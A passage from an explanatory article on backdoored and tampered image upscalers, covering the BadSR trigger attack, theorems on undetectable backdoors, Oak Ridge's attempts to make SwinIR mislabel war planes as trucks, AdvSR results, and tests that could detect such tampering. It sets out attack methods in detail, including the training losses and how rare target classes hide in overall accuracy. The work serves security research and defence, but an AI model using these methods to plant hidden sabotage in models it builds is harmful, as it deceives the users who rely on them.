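| RCAN | 29.51 → 29.45 dB | 88.3% | 89.5 → 86.9% | 69.8% |
| ESRGAN | 28.66 → 28.61 dB | 87.9% | 88.6 → 84.6% | 71.3% |
| SwinIR | 30.05 → 29.98 dB | 80.9% | 90.0 → 87.9% | 73.6% |
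| LIIF | 29.02 → 28.85 dB | 85.7% | 89.8 → 87.3% | 74.9% |

On clean inputs, the backdoor lowered PSNR by less than 0.2 dB in every test. This is too small a change to arouse suspicion, since two training runs without a backdoor could easily differ by as much. Classifier accuracy was a better clue, falling by 1.4 to 4.3 percentage points on clean images across the three classifiers tested. A user who compared the backdoored upscaler with a clean one might therefore notice a problem without ever encountering the trigger, though such a small drop could have many other causes.

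With the trigger present, success rates across the five upscalers and three test collections ranged from 80.9% to 90.1%. Guo and colleagues measured success with a separate classifier, which they trained to judge whether an enlargement showed the target picture. They acknowledge that their upscalers could not generate the target in full, so an enlargement could count as a success without fully reproducing it. The classifier was right 92.4% of the time on its own test, so differences of a few points between upscalers mean little.

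An upscaler that learned the poisoned pairs perfectly would produce pictures that looked almost normal, because the large pictures in those pairs did. But the team reports that the actual enlargements showed distinct features of the target. Without a test on viewers, it is hard to know whether people would notice these features or take them for ordinary artefacts.

Attack success rates on the enlarged images ranged from 66.9% to 78.6% against the three classifiers and from 62.4% to 70.2% against three object detectors, which were tested on the Pascal VOC dataset. Any wrong label or failed detection counted as a success, so these rates are untargeted and include ordinary errors.

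The classification and detection tests also don't include a clean upscaler given pictures with the trigger. The trigger is noise designed to disrupt an upscaler, much like the perturbations that Choi and colleagues used, so a clean upscaler might also produce misleading enlargements from those pictures. The results therefore don't show how much of the damage came from the backdoor and how much from the noise.

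### Compression and reduced colour depth

Guo and colleagues tested two ways a defender might destroy a faint trigger by simplifying the small training pictures before the upscaler learns from them. Reducing the colour depth, so that each pixel has fewer possible brightness values, left the attack's success rate at 70% or more on every upscaler. JPEG compression weakened the attack as picture quality fell, with a marked drop for ESRGAN, but heavy compression also removes detail that the upscaler needs to learn.

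These tests simulate a developer cleaning a dataset before training, so they don't show what would happen if a user compressed a picture before giving it to a finished BadSR upscaler. Jiang and colleagues tested their own backdoor by altering pictures before upscaling. Reducing colour depth had little effect on the attack, and compression harmed the network's normal output more than it harmed the attack.

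### Why ordinary tests cannot reveal the backdoor

If an upscaler handles 10,000 randomly chosen photographs correctly, the tester can be about 95% confident that it would mishandle fewer than 3 in every 10,000 photographs of the same kind. That estimate is useful if future users also supply ordinary photographs. But an attacker doesn't choose pictures at random, and a picture with the trigger will almost never turn up in the test set. A well-made backdoored upscaler should therefore still score high on clean pictures.

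Adding random noise to the test pictures would hardly help a tester find the trigger. A small colour picture 32 pixels square has 3,072 values. If each can rise by one step, fall by one step or stay the same, there are about 10^1,465 possible patterns. A blind search is hopeless, even though patterns similar to the trigger may also work.

A more promising approach is to search for a trigger using the model's weights, or to look for signs of one in the model's behaviour. Many such methods are designed for classifiers, and Jiang and colleagues point out that they do not apply directly to networks that output pictures. The team adapted one that blends a suspicious picture with many clean ones and checks whether the outputs stay unusually alike. The adapted method failed because the blending destroyed the trigger.

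In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) investigate whether any test could be good enough to find a backdoor. They imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank checks the classifier's accuracy on sample applications and finds nothing wrong. But the company knows how to change a few minor details in any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it.

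They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient program can tell the backdoored classifier from one produced by honest training. Whether an attacker can achieve this depends on what the examiner is allowed to see. If the examiner can only submit inputs and read the answers, an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier, provided one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Mathematicians have not proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography relies on them.

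The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored classifier checks each input for a valid signature and changes its answer only when it finds one. Without the key, an examiner cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original give different answers.

An examiner who can read the weights might find the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that some backdoors can survive this inspection, but only in certain networks with a single hidden layer and random first-layer weights. The attacker replaces these weights with numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving mathematical problems that researchers believe are too hard to solve in practice.

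Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, later proved a similar result for a class of deep networks, although the first layer must still consist of fixed random weights. Their backdoor makes very different inputs produce almost the same output, which is not the kind of error that BadSR causes. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, proved undetectability for ordinary image classifiers, but only relative to clean models with added noise. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, conjectured that their backdoor is undetectable.

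None of these theorems shows that BadSR is undetectable, because they concern other kinds of network and an attacker who controls the training or the weights. BadSR's attacker only supplies data. The 2022 work suggests that an examiner with full access to the model would probably detect backdoors planted through poisoned data.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) gives a reason to expect poisoned data to hide a backdoor less well. If a model can learn from labelled examples which inputs should set off the backdoor, a defender with the same number of examples can learn the rule too by repeating the training. The defender needs full access to the model and must know which examples contain the trigger. Kaneko's experiments used language models, and the proof excludes training inputs that the attacker has optimised against a secret, so it may not cover every attack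 on an upscaler. A developer who kept BadSR's dataset would have all the poisoned pairs but would still have to work out which ones they were.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to make any backdoor useless. The obvious method is to train the model further on clean pictures. Jiang and colleagues tried this on their noise-removing networks, with a tenth as many pictures as the original training set. When the trigger was present, the outputs still scored above 0.99 SSIM against the bug picture. According to the 2022 work, an attacker can rewrite any neural network, making it modestly larger, so that the standard method of further training leaves it unchanged.

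A defender can also run the model on several copies of each input, each with random noise added, and average the outputs. This can neutralise a backdoor if the added noise is much larger than the attacker's change. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change, and adding more noise eventually makes the model useless on clean inputs.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, replied to the undetectability theorem with methods that provably remove backdoors in some cases. The defender processes every model the same way, whether or not it has a backdoor. They compare this to washing hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

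One example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers, keeping only the last digit, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. Suppose a user wants to know 3 + 4. Asking directly is risky, because the program may get that input wrong. Instead, the user picks a random digit, say 6, and asks for 3 + 6, which gives 9, and 4 − 6, which gives 8 when only the last digit counts. Adding 9 and 8 then gives 7, the right answer. All three calculations are correct about 61% of the time, so the user can repeat the process with different random digits and take the most common answer, without knowing which inputs the program gets wrong.

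This works because addition has a simple structure that lets the user replace one question with several random ones. The proofs for machine learning likewise require the correct answers to follow, at least approximately, a function from certain families, such as linear functions or polynomials. The model must also be accurate on average, which a user can check with a sample of labelled data. The attacker may tamper with the model in any way that preserves this accuracy, but cannot change the correct answers.

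Some of these methods produce a clean model, while others correct the answer for one input at a time. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the methods could eventually work on real systems. The functions in their proofs are much simpler than the relation between a photograph and the name of the object in it, and the proofs do not cover programs that output whole pictures. A user who suspects an upscaler therefore cannot yet clean it with these methods.

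## Four attempts at Oak Ridge to hide an attack inside an upscaler

In their October 2025 report, Reid and colleagues tried to build a tampered upscaler that needs no trigger and works on pictures the attacker has never touched. The upscaler receives only a small picture and no label, but it has to make a classifier mislabel one class of object wherever that class appears.

Without a trigger, the attack is easier to deliver but harder to hide. A user who enlarges pictures of war planes, the class attacked at Oak Ridge, would encounter the attack often, and anyone with a few labelled pictures of war planes could test for it.

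The team made four attempts, and only the last one partly worked. It published the three failures as a guide for other researchers.

### The upscaler, the classifier and the pictures

The upscaler was *SwinIR* (Liang, Cao and colleagues, 2021), which Guo and colleagues also used in their backdoor tests. It handles coarse content and fine detail separately. A single convolutional layer extracts features from the small picture and passes them straight to the end of the network, which preserves broad shapes and colours. A stack of transformer layers restores the fine detail. Each transformer layer divides the picture into windows of 8 by 8 positions, and every position draws on the others in its window, giving the most weight to the relevant ones. Every second layer shifts the windows by half their width so that information can cross their borders. The network then adds the coarse and fine features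 together and produces the larger picture.

The standard SwinIR has 11.8 million parameters, about a quarter as many as EDSR, and scored higher than older upscalers on most of the usual test collections. Its developers trained it to minimise the absolute difference, pixel by pixel, between its output and the true large picture. This measure, the L1 loss, contains no information about what the picture shows. The Oak Ridge team started from the published weights of a version that doubles width and height, and trained it further in each attempt.

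The classifier was YOLOv11, which Ultralytics released in September 2024 and has since followed with a newer model. YOLO models are best known for finding objects in pictures, but some give the whole picture a single label. Ultralytics had trained its classifier on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The Oak Ridge team kept most of the weights and retrained the final layer to distinguish 43 ImageNet classes. Forty were kinds of vehicle, and the other three were sharks, strawberries and triceratops.

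The team made the small pictures by blurring the originals slightly and keeping every second pixel in each direction. The upscaler then had to restore them to full size. The team reserved 50 pictures from each class, 2,150 in all, for the final test and did not use them for training or for choosing between versions of the upscaler.

In all four attempts, the attacker had full access to the classifier. An attacker who publishes an upscaler for strangers may not have this access, since strangers can use any classifier they like. Many use public models such as YOLO, perhaps with a retrained final layer, but the team did not test whether an upscaler built to mislead one classifier would mislead another.

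### Noise made for each picture

Reid and colleagues first tried training the upscaler on pictures that already contained the attack. For each large training picture, they calculated faint noise that would make the classifier give a wrong label. They used a method by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which weighs the size of the change against the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer. They added the noise to the large picture and left the paired small picture unchanged. An upscaler that learned to reproduce the large pictures exactly would also reproduce the noise, so every enlargement would mislead the classifier.

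With the noise added, the training pictures looked almost normal, but the classifier mislabelled them with high confidence. However, the upscaler trained on them did not learn the attack. Reid and colleagues explain that the noise was different for every picture and depended on the picture's class. An upscaler is trained without class labels, so it could not learn when to add noise or what kind to add.

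Training can cancel noise of this sort. Suppose many training pictures contain nearly the same patch of sky. The noise raises one pixel by 3 brightness steps in 30% of them, lowers it by 3 in another 30%, and leaves it alone in the rest. The upscaler receives the same small patch each time and can produce only one output. If it adds 3 steps, it is off by 3.0 steps on average, but if it adds nothing, it is off by 1.8, so it does best by ignoring the noise.

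*Noise2Noise* (Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues, 2018) used the same effect to train a network to clean up noisy photographs, with only noisy photographs as targets. The network scored 31.61 dB, compared with 31.63 dB when trained on clean targets. The noise in that study was random, whereas the Oak Ridge noise was determined by the picture and the classifier, so a more powerful upscaler might have found some pattern in it. The comparison makes the Oak Ridge failure unsurprising but doesn't prove what caused it.

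No user could have noticed this attack, because the finished upscaler was harmless. A developer who unknowingly trained on such pictures would probably also get a harmless upscaler, but the evidence for this is only one experiment.

### One pattern for every picture

Noise that is identical in every picture does not cancel out. If a pattern raises a given pixel by 3 steps throughout the training set, the upscaler does best by raising it too. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) had already shown that a single faint pattern could make a leading classifier mislabel most natural photographs, including ones not used to calculate the pattern.

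Reid and colleagues computed such a pattern for their own classifier and refined it until it changed the label on more than 90% of the pictures they used. They limited the change in each pixel value to 10, apparently on the usual scale of 0 to 255. They call the result somewhat subtle. The classifier was less confident in its wrong labels than it was with the noise from the first attempt.

This time the upscaler learned to add the pattern to its enlargements, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 90% to 62% across all classes, although the attack was meant to affect only one. A user could notice this without opening a picture, because the classifier would mislabel about 38 of 100 labelled pictures instead of 10.

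The upscaler also seems to have weakened the pattern. The original pattern changed so many labels that accuracy should have fallen much further than 62% if the upscaler had reproduced it at full strength. This is possibly because SwinIR processes every region of a picture in much the same way, with little information about where each region is. It may have picked up the pattern's general texture but not its exact layout.

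After the two failures, the team looked for something between noise that differs in every picture and noise that is the same in all of them. It concluded that this would be hard to achieve by altering training pictures, and turned to the training objective.

### Suppressing one class

An attacker who trains the upscaler can change what the training rewards. For the third attempt, Reid and colleagues left the training pictures clean and chose the upscaler's weights to

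minimise pₛ(M(y)) + λ |x − M(y)|.

Here y is the small picture, x is the true large one and M(y) is the upscaler's enlargement. The classifier assigns probability pₛ to the source class s, which is war plane. The first term rewards the upscaler for lowering that probability. The second is the ordinary L1 loss, which keeps the enlargement close to the true picture, and λ sets the weight of this loss. The classifier does not change.

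The team called this a shrouding loss because it was meant to make one class invisible. The classifier stopped predicting the source class, but its accuracy on the other classes also collapsed. The team gives no figures for this attempt and attributes the damage to an overly aggressive objective.

The formula also does not directly protect the other classes. Suppose the classifier assigns an enlarged image of a car 70% probability for "car" and 0.1% for "war plane". If the upscaler then changes the image so that the classifier assigns 70% to "strawberry" and 0% to "war plane", the first term improves very slightly, even though the car is now misclassified. Only the L1 loss discourages this change, and it measures brightness without regard to which details the classifier depends on.

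Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, had met the same difficulty with noise added directly to pictures. They pointed out that if a pattern fools a classifier on every class, the errors are so obvious that users will become suspicious. They wanted a pattern that would harm only 5 classes out of 100. When they calculated it from pictures of those 5 classes alone, accuracy fell by 63 percentage points on the 5 and by 54 on the other 95. Adding a separate term that rewarded unchanged answers on the other classes made the attack more selective but weaker, with accuracy falling by 49 points on the 5 classes and by 17 on the rest.

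### Relabelling war planes as trailer trucks

The fourth attempt at Oak Ridge protects the other classes in a similar way. The upscaler's weights now

minimise −log p_w(M(y)) + λ |x − M(y)|,

where w is the label that the attacker wants for the picture. For 42 of the classes, w is simply the correct label. For war planes, the source class, w is "trailer truck", the target class. The first term, called cross-entropy, is small when the classifier is confident of the wanted label and grows quickly when it isn't. With natural logarithms, a probability of 90% costs 0.1, and a probability of 1% costs 4.6. An upscaler that turned cars into strawberries would now pay heavily for it.

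Training also has to teach the upscaler to respond to war planes without a label identifying them. It can do so because the small picture contains clues such as wings and tails, and Liang and colleagues designed SwinIR to treat regions differently depending on their content. But the upscaler might not recognise planes at all, and might instead alter every picture in a way that affects only the classifier's decisions about planes. The accuracy figures fit either explanation, but the difference matters to users, who would see flaws only in planes in the first case and in every picture in the second.

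The team tested two saved versions of this upscaler, from epoch 5 and epoch 30 of its training. An epoch is one pass through the training pictures.

| | Original large pictures | Enlarged, epoch 5 | Enlarged, epoch 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| War planes labelled correctly | 82% | 10% | 36% |
| War planes labelled "trailer truck" | not given | 36% | 28% |
| War planes given another wrong label | not given | 54% | 36% |

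The classifier recognised war planes in 41 of the 50 original test pictures, in 5 after the epoch 5 version of the upscaler enlarged them, and in 18 after the epoch 30 version did. These drops are far too large to be chance. The number labelled "trailer truck" differs by only 4 between the two versions, which could easily be chance.

The attack was much better at hiding war planes than at disguising them as trucks. At epoch 5, the untargeted success rate was 90% and the targeted rate 36%, so most of the misclassified planes were labelled as something other than trucks. That would be enough for an attacker who only wants planes to go unrecognised, but not for one who needs a consistent false label, since planes given various wrong labels look more like a malfunction and could prompt an investigation.

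A person who browsed the pictures by label would also quickly find the planes labelled as trucks, without any list of correct answers. If the classifier got 45 of the 50 real trailer trucks in the balanced test set right, it would have labelled at least 63 pictures as trailer trucks, including 18 war planes. In real use, the proportion of planes under that label would depend on how common planes and trucks are.

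The table's 82% is a weak baseline because it was measured on the original large pictures. Even a clean upscaler would lose some accuracy, since it cannot restore all the lost detail. The proper comparison would be with SwinIR trained in the same way but without the attack. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues included one in their later study, where the classifier misread 10% of war planes after a clean SwinIR enlarged the images. That test used 20 classes, so the figure doesn't carry over exactly, but ordinary enlargement is very unlikely to explain a drop from 82% to 36%, let alone to 10%.

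### Epoch 5 or epoch 30

The two versions exist because the attack and the picture quality peaked at different times. The team checked the upscaler on a separate set of pictures every five epochs. Accuracy on war planes fell sharply to its lowest point at epoch 5, while SSIM, the measure of structural similarity, was highest around epoch 30. The team stopped training after 75 epochs because these measures had settled, although the combined loss was still falling slowly.

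Reid and colleagues attribute the difference in timing to the kind of feedback each term gives. Cross-entropy gives strong, simple feedback because the classifier either leans towards the target label or it doesn't. The L1 loss requires the upscaler to match the true picture pixel by pixel, but many different changes could tip the classifier towards "trailer truck", and the upscaler only has to find one.

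The starting point probably matters too. The published SwinIR was already a good upscaler but had not been trained to mislead a classifier. At first, then, the classifier would have recognized the enlarged war planes, so the first term would have been high and a crude change could reduce it at once. The L1 loss could not be reduced as easily. Training seems to have found a crude attack first and then repaired the damage to the pictures over many epochs, which weakened the attack somewhat.

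The epoch-5 version is a strong attack, but a viewer can see it. The team describes severe colour distortion on the plane in its example picture. Colour across a whole object is coarse content, so the tampering went beyond the fine detail that even a clean upscaler has to guess, where a change would be easier to hide. It would also be odd for an upscaler to distort planes but not other objects, and a user who noticed the pattern might become suspicious.

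The team says the flaws at epoch 30 are much subtler but still visible on close inspection. The attack is also less dependable, since the classifier still recognises about one war plane in three. If someone took three photographs of the same plane and the classifier's errors on them were independent, at least one label would be correct 74% of the time at epoch 30, compared with 27% at epoch 5. Photographs of one plane have a lot in common, so the real benefit of taking several is probably smaller.

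An attacker's choice between the versions depends on whether anyone will look at the pictures. If they go straight into an automated system and no one sees them, the colour distortion doesn't matter and epoch 5 is the better choice. If an analyst sees each enlargement next to its label, even epoch 30 may soon be discovered, because the analyst can still see a plane labelled "trailer truck" or some other wrong name, however well the noise is hidden. The attacker would then have to rely on the analyst blaming the classifier for the error.

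Reid and colleagues say in their abstract that a tampered upscaler can produce high-quality enlargements, but they acknowledge in their conclusion that people can still see the attacks. The conclusion is the fairer summary of the evidence. The team did not ask any viewers, and its own judgement could err in either direction. Researchers will spot the attack sooner than a user would because they know what it looks like and can compare the enlargement with an original that the user doesn't have.

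The fourth attempt was therefore only a partial success by the team's own standard, since a user who notices the attack may abandon the upscaler. The team proposed to rebalance the two terms and to restrict the attack to certain spatial frequencies, which would limit how coarse or fine the added pattern could be. It planned to use the visible attacks as an easy first test for detectors. In September 2026, Reid and colleagues reported that they had since made the attack less perceptible and extended it to classifiers with more classes.

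### How overall accuracy hides the attack

A person who reads only the overall accuracy would have seen it fall from 87.3% on the original pictures to 84.6% on the epoch-5 enlargements. Each class contributes to such a fall in proportion to its size:

contribution = share of images × fall in that class's accuracy.

War planes made up one forty-third of the test set, and accuracy on them fell by 72 percentage points, so they account for 72/43, or about 1.7, of the 2.7 points lost overall. The classifier made about 58 more errors on the enlargements than on the originals, 36 of them on war planes. The other 42 classes account for the remaining point, with accuracy on them falling from about 87.4% to 86.4%. Ordinary loss of detail might explain all of that drop, so there is no clear sign that the attack harmed the other classes.

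Someone who runs the same test pictures through the system before and after installing the upscaler could notice a fall of 2.7 points, but might attribute it to enlarged pictures being worse than originals. The fall is even harder to detect with a fresh sample each time, because chance alone can move the result on 2,150 pictures by about 1.4 points in either direction.

The test set at Oak Ridge also made the attack easier to see than it would be in most real collections, because every class was equally common. The same drops in war-plane accuracy would have these effects on the overall figure if war planes were more or less common:

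| War planes as a share of all images | Overall fall from war planes, epoch 5 | Overall fall from war planes, epoch 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 14.4 points | 9.2 points |
| 1 in 43 | 1.7 points | 1.1 points |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.07 points | 0.05 points |

At one in 1,000, the stronger version of the attack would add about 7 errors to a test of 10,000 pictures. No one would notice that in the overall accuracy, even with a fixed set of test pictures and a clean upscaler to compare against. The objects that matter most to a security analyst are often rare, so overall accuracy is least likely to reveal the attacks that would do the most harm.

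An attack on one class can lower overall accuracy by at most that class's share of the images. Dahme (2026), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, states this limit and illustrates it with a program that identifies vehicles by their sound at road junctions. Trucks made up about 3% of the recordings. Relabeling 48 truck recordings as cars in the training data makes the program mistake about 96% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy remains at 87.6%. The test involved only a few dozen trucks, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but the limit follows from arithmetic and holds for any classifier.

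### Testing ten war planes

If one in 1,000 pictures shows a war plane, a test of 10,000 pictures includes about ten of them. Counting those ten separately is enough to expose the attack most of the time, but averaging them in with the other pictures hides it.

Suppose a user takes ten small pictures that are known to show war planes, enlarges them and counts how many the classifier gets right. If it recognises 82% of war planes, as it did in the original pictures, it should get about 8 right. With the epoch-30 upscaler it should get 3 or 4, and with the epoch-5 version only 1. The user needs a cut-off between these figures. If p is the chance of a correct answer on each picture and the pictures are independent, the probability of exactly k correct answers out of ten is

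[10! / (k! (10 − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ.

The chance of an alarm is the sum of the probabilities for every k up to the cut-off. This is the chance of catching the epoch-30 upscaler when p = 0.36, and the chance of a false alarm about a clean upscaler when p = 0.82.

| Raise an alarm at | Catches the epoch-30 version | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer correct | 73% | 0.4% |
| 5 or fewer correct | 89% | 2% |
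| 6 or fewer correct | 97% | 9% |

A cut-off of five looks sensible, and it would also catch the epoch-5 version almost every time. Testing twenty pictures would work even better, since an alarm at 11 or fewer correct would catch the epoch-30 version more than 97% of the time, with false alarms in about one test in 200.

Ten pictures are enough for this test because the attack has no trigger and so affects ordinary pictures. The same ten pictures of war planes would not help a user detect a BadSR upscaler, whose attack depends on a trigger. The user can shrink ten labelled photographs instead of finding real low-resolution ones.

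The calculation assumes that the pictures are independent. If they are ten frames from one video of one plane, the classifier may get them all right or all wrong together. The false-alarm rate also depends on the 82% figure, which comes from only 50 pictures. If the true figure were 70%, a clean upscaler would set off the alarm 15% of the time. The best remedy is to run a clean upscaler on the same pictures and compare the results.

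A more serious difficulty is that the user doesn't know which class the attacker chose. Testing all 43 classes takes 430 labelled pictures, and if the classifier recognised 82% of the pictures in every class, a clean upscaler would fail on at least one class about 60% of the time. To reduce these false alarms, the user can retest each failed class on ten new pictures. A clean upscaler would then have about a 2% chance of failing twice on any of the 43 classes, while the epoch-30 version would still fail both tests about 80% of the time.

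An attacker who expects this check could settle for a weaker attack. If the upscaler lowered accuracy on war planes only to 60%, the ten-picture test would catch it 37% of the time. Testing fifty labelled pictures of war planes, with an alarm if 35 or fewer are classified correctly, would raise that to about 95%, with about 3% false alarms. The classifier would still label most war planes correctly under this weaker attack, so the check limits the damage even when it misses the attack.

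The enlarged pictures also have to go through the classifier the user relies on. The Oak Ridge team trained its upscaler against one classifier, and a different one might label the same enlargements correctly, which would make the upscaler seem safe.

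## AdvSR, one attack tried on three upscalers

In February 2026, Duba-Sullivan and colleagues at Oak Ridge returned to their fourth attempt, revised the loss, named the method AdvSR and tried it on three upscalers instead of one. They also trained a clean version of each upscaler on the same pictures for comparison, which the earlier experiment lacked.

Much of the set-up stayed the same. The upscalers double a picture's width and height, the classifier is YOLOv11 with a retrained final layer, and the attacker wants it to label war planes as trucks. (The target class, "tractor trailer", is another ImageNet name for the earlier "trailer truck".) This time the team used two versions of the classifier. One distinguishes five classes, and the other 20, which are 19 kinds of vehicle and strawberries.

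SRCNN, from 2014, is the oldest of the three upscalers, and Reid and colleagues call it the first to use deep learning. It enlarges the image by bicubic interpolation, then sharpens it with only three convolutional layers. EDSR, from 2017, is a much deeper convolutional network, and SwinIR is the transformer used in the earlier attempts.

### The loss and the weight inside it

AdvSR's loss again has one part for classification and one for fidelity to the original picture. The attacker chooses the upscaler's weights to

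minimise −log p_w(M(y)) + λ F(x, M(y)).

The first part is the same as in the fourth attempt: w is the label the attacker wants, M(y) the enlargement and x the true large picture. F measures how far the enlargement is from the original:

F(x, M(y)) = |x − M(y)| + k Σ |ψₗ(x) − ψₗ(M(y))|.

The earlier loss used only the pixel error, |x − M(y)|. The sum is a new perceptual term that compares the responses ψₗ to both pictures at several layers of VGG, a network trained to classify photographs. The constant k keeps the two terms on a similar scale. Pixel error alone tends to favour blur, because when the position of an edge is uncertain, an upscaler minimises the error by averaging the possibilities. The perceptual term penalises the missing texture.

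LPIPS compares pictures in much the same way, so this training rewards something close to a good LPIPS score, just as the pixel error rewards a good PSNR. A good score on either measure is therefore weak evidence that a tampered upscaler is harmless.

The weight λ determines how much damage to the picture the training allows for a better attack. If λ is 20, a change that lowers the classification part by 0.1 is worth making only if it raises F by less than 0.005. If λ is 2, the limit is 0.05.

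A suitable λ is hard to guess because the two parts can differ greatly in size. The team therefore set it through a ratio r:

λ = r × (classification part at the start) / (F at the start).

"At the start" means before the upscaler has learned any of the attack. With r = 1 the two parts begin equal, and a smaller r gives more weight to the attack. The earlier attempt balanced the parts the same way, in effect with r fixed at 1. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues tried several values for each upscaler. Smaller values made the classifier label more planes as trucks but could lower picture quality and accuracy on the other classes. The team chose a larger r for SRCNN than for EDSR and SwinIR, which it says have the capacity to maintain picture quality with less emphasis on fidelity.

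### Five classes and 20 classes

The test used 50 pictures from each class. Each arrow shows the change from the clean upscaler to the tampered one. The "success" figures for clean upscalers are the classifier's ordinary errors on war planes.

| Classes | Upscaler | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS | Targeted success | Untargeted success | Non-source accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | SRCNN | 26.59 → 25.99 | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.15 → 0.26 | 4 → 82% | 4 → 82% | 98.5 → 97.0% |
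| 5 | EDSR | 27.50 → 26.31 | 0.85 → 0.82 | 0.13 → 0.21 | 4 → 68% | 4 → 68% | 98.0 → 97.5% |
| 5 | SwinIR | 27.34 → 27.59 | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.12 → 0.14 | 4 → 80% | 4 → 80% | 98.0 → 98.0% |
| 20 | SRCNN | 26.12 → 23.44 | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.15 → 0.35 | 0 → 24% | 12 → 40% | 89.9 → 84.7% |
| 20 | EDSR | 26.85 → 20.33 | 0.85 → 0.51 | 0.13 → 0.48 | 0 → 14% | 10 → 34% | 90.1 → 87.8% |
| 20 | SwinIR | 26.05 → 20.57 | 0.84 → 0.48 | 0.12 → 0.51 | 0 → 26% | 10 → 60% | 90.3 → 85.4% |

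With five classes, the tampered SwinIR was the best attack the Oak Ridge team had reported up to then. The classifier labelled 40 of the 50 war planes as tractor trailers, up from 2 with the clean SwinIR, and did as well as before on everything else. Neither PSNR nor SSIM fell. PSNR rose, but by far less than it usually varies between pictures, so the rise probably means nothing. The team saw subtle artefacts along edges and in plain backgrounds.

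SRCNN misled the classifier just as often but damaged the pictures more. Its PSNR fell by only 0.6 dB, but its LPIPS rose from 0.15 to 0.26, a large change given that the clean version's LPIPS scores typically varied by only about 0.06 from picture to picture. A user who relied on PSNR might accept this upscaler, but also computing LPIPS would give them a reason to look more closely.

With 20 classes, targeted success fell to between 14% and 26% and PSNR dropped by 2.7 to 6.5 dB. The team's example pictures show visible artefacts and distorted colours, so someone looking at them would probably notice that something is wrong. The abstract's claim of high success with minimal loss of quality applies only to the five-class test, yet the team calls 20 classes a realistic upper bound for security work, where a classifier often has to distinguish only a few kinds of object.

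The attack still favoured the chosen label. SwinIR caused the classifier to mislabel 30 of the 50 planes, 13 of them as tractor trailers. If the errors had been spread evenly across the 19 wrong classes, fewer than two planes would have been labelled tractor trailers.

### Flaws in every picture

The earlier Oak Ridge results didn't show whether a tampered upscaler recognises planes or simply alters every picture. SRCNN has only three layers and computes each pixel from a small surrounding patch, usually far too small to contain a whole plane. It still made the classifier mislabel 82% of the planes, while accuracy on the other classes fell by only 1.5 percentage points. An upscaler therefore doesn't need to identify what a picture shows. Changing local texture can be enough, if the change moves the classifier from "war plane" to "tractor trailer" and has little effect on its other decisions.

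The 20-class scores also imply that most of the damage from the tampered SwinIR was to pictures of things other than war planes. The average SSIM over the 20 equal classes fell by 0.36. Since SSIM can't go below −1, completely ruining every war plane picture would have lowered that average by no more than about 0.09.

Someone inspecting an upscaler by eye therefore doesn't have to guess the source class, because any picture might show the flaws. But flaws that appear across all classes are also easier to blame on a poor upscaler.

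### The accuracy figures

Duba-Sullivan and colleagues report accuracy on war planes and on the other classes separately. With equal class sizes, the two can be combined into the overall accuracy that a user would normally see:

| Classes | SRCNN | EDSR | SwinIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.0 → 81.2% | 97.6 → 84.4% | 97.6 → 82.4% |
| 20 | 89.8 → 83.5% | 90.1 → 86.7% | 90.3 → 83.1% |

The five-class SwinIR, whose pictures look best, lowers overall accuracy by 15.2 points. Anyone with labelled test pictures of every class would see that drop at once, and results broken down by class would show accuracy on war planes falling from 96% to 20%. Ten labelled planes would also be enough to notice the problem, since the classifier would get only about two or three of them right with any of the three tampered upscalers.

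With 20 classes, SwinIR lowers overall accuracy by only 7.2 points, although its pictures are far worse. War planes, the target class, account for 2.5 of those points and the other 19 classes for 4.7, so most of the loss is in classes the attack did not target.

These comparisons depend on how common war planes are. If they made up one picture in 1,000 and the accuracy on each group stayed the same, the five-class SwinIR would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.1 points, from 98.0% to 97.9%, while the 20-class version would still lower it by 4.9 points. The more selective attack, though easier to notice in a balanced test, would therefore be harder to notice in a realistic collection.

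### A user without labelled pictures

Many users have no test set and see only a stream of enlarged pictures and labels. If the classifier sorts 10,000 pictures, ten of which show war planes, the five-class SwinIR will make it label about eight of the ten as tractor trailers. An analyst who looks at one of those eight will see that the label is wrong, but one who is searching for war planes will open the pictures labelled "war plane" and miss all eight.

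The eight planes are also hard to find by chance. If a fifth of the collection shows tractor trailers, the planes are mixed in with about 2,000 trucks, and someone who opens 50 of those pictures at random has an 18% chance of seeing even one plane. Counting labels would hardly help either. At 98% accuracy, the classifier makes about 200 ordinary errors on the other pictures, and if a few dozen of those are other objects mislabeled as war planes, eight missing planes won't stand out in the total.

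Some systems send an image to a person when the classifier's confidence is low. This check might miss the attack, because the wrong labels can come with high confidence. Reid and colleagues show examples from a refined version of AdvSR in which the classifier labelled warplanes as trailer trucks with 97% to 99.9% confidence.

### How ordinary errors provide cover

At about 27 dB, the clean upscalers already make errors large enough to hide an attacker's changes. When the upscaler's errors and the attacker's changes are unrelated, their squares add, so the larger of the two makes up most of the total squared error.

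How much cover this gives depends on how good the upscaler is:

| Clean upscaler's PSNR | Typical error | PSNR after adding changes of 4 steps | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 dB | 11.4 steps | 26.5 dB | 0.5 dB |
| 33 dB | 5.7 steps | 31.3 dB | 1.7 dB |
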